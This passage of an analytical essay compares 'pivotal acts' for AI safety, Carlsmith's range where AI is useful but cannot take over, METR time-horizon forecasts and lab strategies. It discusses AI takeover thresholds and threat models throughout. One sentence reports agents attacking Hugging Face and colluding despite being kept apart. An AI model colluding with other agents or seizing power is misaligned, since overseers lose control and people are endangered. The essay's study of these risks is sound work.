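One participant replied that this wouldn't be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or better algorithms would let old chips run AGI. Another disagreed, arguing that for someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would mean 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. No sane government would start a nuclear war for this, but the example shows that people sometimes say humans can't do something when humans could but won't. The same is true of enforcing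 the draft treaty, which governments could do by far less destructive means.

Yudkowsky counts people's unwillingness to perform an act as part of its difficulty. He couldn't imagine the owners of the leading AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly agreeing to any pivotal act. But an act that uses powerful AI faces the same obstacle. Christiano points out that an AI strong enough to restrict everyone's computers would also let its owner dictate a new world order, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their survival. Christiano thinks ordinary political influence is unlikely to achieve as much, but that its chance of success is still higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances.

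A weak AI working with willing governments might therefore be enough. The governments would supply the inspectors, laws and threats of force, and the AI would only have to supply what they lacked. Yudkowsky could reply that willing governments don't need to wait for AI. However, a government may reject a pause today because it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating, and it might accept one if weak AI helped engineers build chips that report their own use.

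*AGI Ruin* warns that even worldwide restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and algorithms stops. The draft treaty is meant to stop both, but governments haven't agreed to it. AI might also help change their minds by providing a convincing demonstration of the danger. Christiano considers this one of AI's useful contributions, but he thinks there is a good chance the world would respond unproductively even if everyone accepted the risk.

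*Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* argues that ordinary malicious software might disable GPUs worldwide without being able to create more dangerous weapons, so nobody would need superhuman AI. The post gives no evidence that this would work. If programmers could do it today, they wouldn't need AI. If they couldn't get past the defences, they would need an AI with at least the hacking ability that OpenAI already treats as critical. Owners would also replace the damaged hardware, as they would after a single attack that melted every GPU.

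### Whether many small contributions could be enough

Christiano rejects the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow. For example, an AI that repaired software flaws would leave fewer computers for another AI to steal. Of the three levels of ability, this would raise D.

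Yudkowsky replies that such help wouldn't stop the next careless developer. For example, he says that using GPT-4 to improve public debate by posting scientific arguments on Twitter might be "cool", but it wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. Arbital similarly objects that a mathematical oracle would be one of many influences on the progress of mathematics, whereas uploaded researchers would be the only ones in existence.

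The disagreement depends on whether modest measures can reach all the projects that create the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 80% and people take twenty modest measures, each of which removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The risk falls to about 10%. But if half the original risk comes from developers whom none of the measures can reach, the total falls only to about 45%, because the measures reduce only the other half.

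Critch agrees with Yudkowsky about weak pivotal acts but rejects the conclusion that one group should use powerful AI to perform a strong one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he quotes the central passage of Yudkowsky's argument and calls it correct and important. He takes the argument as a reason not to give one actor that much power, and prefers a pivotal process. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out a pivotal process, since no single AI in it would have to be able to stop every other project.

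Dividing the work among many weak AIs makes the process safer only if they don't join forces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined forces even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

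## How the choice of task changes forecasts and plans

Two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give very different dates for a pivotal act. One may be thinking of an AI that helps inspectors enforce a treaty, and the other of an AI that uploads human researchers. The choice of act also affects how dangerous the AI has to be and what its developers need to learn first. Four comparisons show where the differences come from:

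1. The act's capability requirement against takeover capability. If the act takes less ability than a takeover, developers can use an AI that would fail if it tried to seize power.
2. The act's capability requirement against the level up to which present methods keep AI reliable. If the act takes more, somebody has to improve those methods first.
3. The date when AI could perform the act against the window. An act is too late if dangerous AI has already spread to many developers.
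4. The time the act gains against the time alignment needs. A year's delay helps little if alignment takes twenty.

| | Melting every GPU | Building aligned successors | Uploading researchers | Pausing by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ability than a takeover? | Probably | Disputed | Probably, to be quick enough | No |
| Do present methods make AI reliable enough? | No | For experiments that people can check | No | Mostly, where experts can test its work |
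| In time for the window? | Only if AI greatly speeds up physical research | Some of the work has started | Perhaps for a two-year window | Yes, if governments agree soon |
| Enough time gained? | About nine months, unless the machines also suppress new chips | None by itself | Thousands of years of thought | Years or decades, if it holds |

These answers are rough, and each assumes the act works as its supporters describe. A pause by agreement does best, mainly because its hardest requirement, the consent of governments, doesn't have to come from an AI.

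The capability level up to which AI is reliable enough also depends on the task. An AI that sometimes cheats might be reliable enough to design a monitoring chip, which engineers can test, but not to release chip-hunting machines, even if the second task required no more ability.

### The range where AI is useful but can't take over

*AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI could radically improve humanity's handling of the alignment problem but couldn't disempower humanity. AI in this range might do alignment research, forecast risks, repair computer security, or help countries negotiate and enforce limits on AI. It might also speed up the science behind uploading.

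The bottom of the range is the capability at which AI becomes useful, and it depends on the task. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help countries coordinate before it is good enough for alignment research, so people who want a treaty could start using AI earlier than people who want automated researchers. The top of the range is the capability an AI would need to take over, which rises as humanity's defences improve.

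This leads to a plan to reach the range, stay there as long as possible, and have AI do a great deal of safety work. If people can hold AI development back for only a limited time, Carlsmith thinks that time may be most useful inside the range, where AI can help them use it. He also gives arguments against waiting until then to slow down. Early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practised it. People also have good reason to distrust a developer who races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment.

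Carlsmith thinks the range may not be useful. It may not exist, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes. It may also be too narrow. If it spans a fourfold increase in the length of task AI can do, and that length doubles every four months, developers will cross the range in eight months unless they slow down. They may also fail to get the useful work out of the AI, especially if they can't tell good safety research from bad.

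Carlsmith calls the area above the range the "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people depend on them choosing not to. He doesn't think all useful work has to stop there, but developers would need real progress on the AIs' motives before entering it.

One commenter objected that this picture puts every AI on a single scale of ability and mostly covers a single developer. The commenter argued that humanity's survival depends on all developers, and that a careful company inside the range gains little if a careless one has already passed through it. Carlsmith agreed that he had simplified and said an earlier essay in his series discussed the differences between developers.

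### How long until AI can do the work

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

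A simple calculation, which is illustrative and not a forecast, shows how much the date depends on the task. Suppose that AI has reached a time horizon of 16 hours and that the horizon keeps doubling every *d* months. The wait for a task that takes a person *L* hours is

*d* × log₂(*L* / 16) months

| Task | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
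| A month of work (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |

The starting point is 16 hours because METR could not measure much beyond that for most of 2026. Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Shorter measurements are also imprecise. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

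Forecasters can also underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

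However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiplication of human time. This supports the formula somewhat, but only over the task lengths that METR has tested.

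In January, one of the method's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". METR's tasks were self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others. Nobody could tell from a three-year horizon whether an AI could do a three-year project alone or only with regular advice from a manager, because none of the tasks included a conversation with a human.

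### Why software is a poor guide to pivotal acts

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. AI does worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. According to the January note, time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

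OpenAI published figures for its own research in November 2026. In October, its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, far below what METR had measured for the best models months earlier. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

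Each of these differences adds the same number of months to the wait, whether the task takes a month or a year:

| Change to the illustrative calculation | Extra wait, 4-month doubling | Extra wait, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizons are 2.3 times too long | 5 months | 8 months |
| AI starts from 3 hours, not 16 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Horizons for this kind of task are 40 times shorter | 21 months | 37 months |
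| Horizons for this kind of task are 100 times shorter | 27 months | 47 months |

A pivotal act that depends on laboratory work or on acting in the open world could therefore be years further off than one that needs only software, even if AI improves equally fast at both kinds of work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data of this kind should replace extrapolations from METR's chart. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's real research grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. Progress was quick at lower success rates, though. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the task length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months.

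Whether a low success rate is good enough depends on the act. If an AI fails at half of its experiments and researchers can check the results, they lose only some time and money, but an AI that releases machines into the atmosphere gets no second try. METR's January note says that some tasks are worth giving to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length. Nobody has such a test, so METR's chart does not show when an AI will be reliable enough to melt every GPU safely.

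The total amount of work matters less than the longest part that people can't divide. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching chip sales records for smugglers is mostly made up of short, separate tasks like these, so AI could already help with it. Alignment research might also divide this way if it consists mainly of day-long experiments. If it needs someone to develop a single idea for a year, the wait in the example is 28 to 49 months.

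METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests and judging arguments are central to deciding whether a successor is safe, so progress in programming may make the aligned-successor plan look closer than it is. One of Carlsmith's main practical worries is that AI may learn to speed up capabilities research well before it can speed up safety research.

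### Arriving inside the window

AI progress is speeding up, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data and staff interviews. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

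Faster AI progress brings some acts forward more than others. Suppose a takeover needs 24 more months of AI progress at the old pace, while an act needs 12 months of AI progress followed by 12 months in a laboratory. At the old pace, both become possible after 24 months. If AI progress becomes twice as fast but the laboratory work doesn't speed up, a takeover becomes possible after 12 months and the act after 18. Uploading would have this problem because a smarter AI wouldn't make neurons in a dish mature faster. Acts that consist mostly of thinking or programming would be less affected.

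Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Six months is less than the shortest estimate of the laboratory work that uploading would require, and 12 months is less than the wait for a month-long task in the example. Mowshowitz is somewhat less alarmed and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks a good plan must work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and must not fail if they happen later.

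In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much time an act really gains

Alignment may need far more time than most pivotal acts would provide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that learning enough to resume AI development safely could take decades of dedicated research. Melting every AI chip once would gain only about nine months.

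Even an act that removes every rival may gain less time than it appears to. Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that the people left in charge could have their own reasons to hurry. He assumes that nearly everything else goes well. In his scenario, a group of enhanced humans builds a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane and gives them unlimited time to work, with no danger from competitors. By majority vote, they can launch a far more powerful AI that acts on its own, or take the vote away from any member whose enhancement has gone wrong.

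The most recently enhanced members then realise that their treatment has changed their values. If the others find out, these members will probably lose their votes and any influence over the final AI. They could confess, or persuade the group to launch the AI soon with a goal that has been around for years and has no known flaws. They are the cleverest people in the group and probably very persuasive. They also have a good argument for haste, since the next treatment might change somebody's values without anyone noticing.

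The goal may have a flaw that nobody has found. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to base an AI's goal on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed for years. Cederborg adds that people who are good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal may not be good at choosing the goal. He wants people to start studying possible goals now rather than rely on having time later.

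The same pressure could arise in ordinary politics. Suppose voters control the limited AI and need a two-thirds majority to launch a more powerful one. A group that has the votes today but is slowly shrinking might launch the more powerful AI before losing its majority.

Cederborg shows that these things could happen but doesn't claim to know how likely they are. One reader objected that anything that fails to gain ample time isn't a pivotal act, and another cited Arbital's uploaded researchers as a counterexample. Cederborg's original title used the term "pivotal act", but he changed it because the term implied that launching the limited AI was a very good thing, which he hadn't meant to claim.

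Running uploads faster wouldn't remove this pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that in each year the group lives through, there is a 5% chance that some faction launches an AI too early. The group then has a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a premature launch. The same odds apply to a coalition of governments and to fifty uploads, though the uploads would live through their 25 years in about 22 hours. Running faster gives the uploads more time relative to outsiders, but it speeds up their quarrels as much as their research.

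### Several options or one bet

People who doubt any single act may hope that one of several will work. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there are three candidate acts and each has a 20% chance of being feasible. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is feasible is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. If all three stand or fall together, it is only 20%.

Melting GPUs and uploading researchers with Arbital's limited AI both need nanotechnology, so their chances of success are probably partly correlated. Suppose three acts all need the same breakthrough, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and each then has an independent 40% chance of working. Each act has a 20% chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 39%. It would be 49% if the acts were independent and 20% if they all succeeded or failed together.

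Extra options are less valuable when different acts require overlapping abilities. If a developer already has one act that is 20% likely to be feasible, a second that works in exactly the same circumstances adds nothing. An unrelated act that is also 20% likely, such as a treaty, would raise the chance that at least one is feasible to 36%. But pursuing both could make one of them less likely, since a laboratory that plans to act alone may frighten the governments whose agreement the treaty needs. Overlap does have one advantage, which is that if the same AI could perform all three acts, its developers could choose whichever needed the least alignment.

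### How the imagined act shapes people's plans

Yudkowsky imagines an AI carrying out an enormous engineering project in the open world. Its developers would have to align a very powerful system before they could learn much from using it, so alignment looks extremely hard and weaker AI looks unlikely to help much. By early 2024, according to a note in Carlsmith's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares both wanted to leave alignment to enhanced humans. That plan requires a long pause in AI development, which makes governments essential.

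Carlsmith imagines many people and AI systems making a large number of improvements, none of which has to be decisive, and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Alignment looks more manageable on this picture, because much of the work can happen before any AI is able to take over. His first priority is automated alignment research, and he wants to restrain AI development mainly to give that research time. He has since joined Anthropic, but writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he speaks only for himself.

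The act people have in mind also affects whether they favour racing. Someone who thinks that the first group with powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else has a reason to want a careful group to build it first. For someone who hopes to spend years in Carlsmith's useful range, a race is harmful because it shortens that period.

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate the risks of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The second column adds the pivotal act that each response most resembles.

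| Response | Closest act | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then use them | Pause by agreement | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The United States races to control AI worldwide | One actor stops the others | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | None | High | High | Medium | Medium |
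| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Sabotage by states | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements, and a reader who expects alignment to be easy would rate the risk of losing control lower in every row. Their research questions also differ by response. For a halt, they ask how governments can monitor chips and what should happen in an emergency. For an American project, they ask how to measure its lead over other countries and which safety research to give to AI first.

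Forecasts can matter more than principles in these disagreements. In a forum reply to a defender of the idea, one researcher opposed using AI for a pivotal act. He guessed that, compared with the defender, he expected advanced AI to arrive later and more developers to share in its rapid progress. He thought governments and companies would keep a large lead over individuals, so they could contain a dangerous AI even after someone had built it, by denying it resources and exposing its plans. He also thought governments could handle AI competently, citing their success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He therefore preferred technical research, persuasion and ordinary policy. But he said he would be much more open to drastic acts if he turned out to be wrong and one laboratory invented an AI that could soon destroy the world.

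The defender had asked him what would protect people in the long run, once anyone could train such an AI on a home computer. He answered that stronger AI run by governments and companies could contain weaker AI. That depends on defence staying ahead of attack, and on at least some of the stronger AI being trustworthy.

### What the laboratories say their AI is for

The leading laboratories describe their AI as a researcher, not as a means of stopping competitors. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both "deep learning and alignment". Carlsmith cites a similar account of Anthropic's strategy from Sam Bowman, a researcher there, who summed up part of it as making the AI "do our homework". Of the acts discussed here, both plans are closest to building aligned successors, so they depend heavily on whether people can check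 an AI's safety research.

They would also speed up AI development. OpenAI wrote in November that readers should not take its reports on research acceleration to mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. An automated researcher that was good at deep learning would have much of the ability needed for this, so OpenAI would have to rely on keeping people in charge. It said people remain central to its research for now, and that the staff time it records for safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September.

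The dates are also a problem. March 2028 is about 16 months after OpenAI's November report, later than the 6 to 12 months in which Christiano thinks a takeover might become possible. If he is right and nobody slows down, OpenAI's automated alignment researcher could arrive after the danger it is supposed to help with.

Several laboratories also say they want more time. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it. A slowdown combined with automated research would look much like Carlsmith's plan. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Amodei made his call while METR was still assessing Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that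 many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR thought development could, by default, speed up further.
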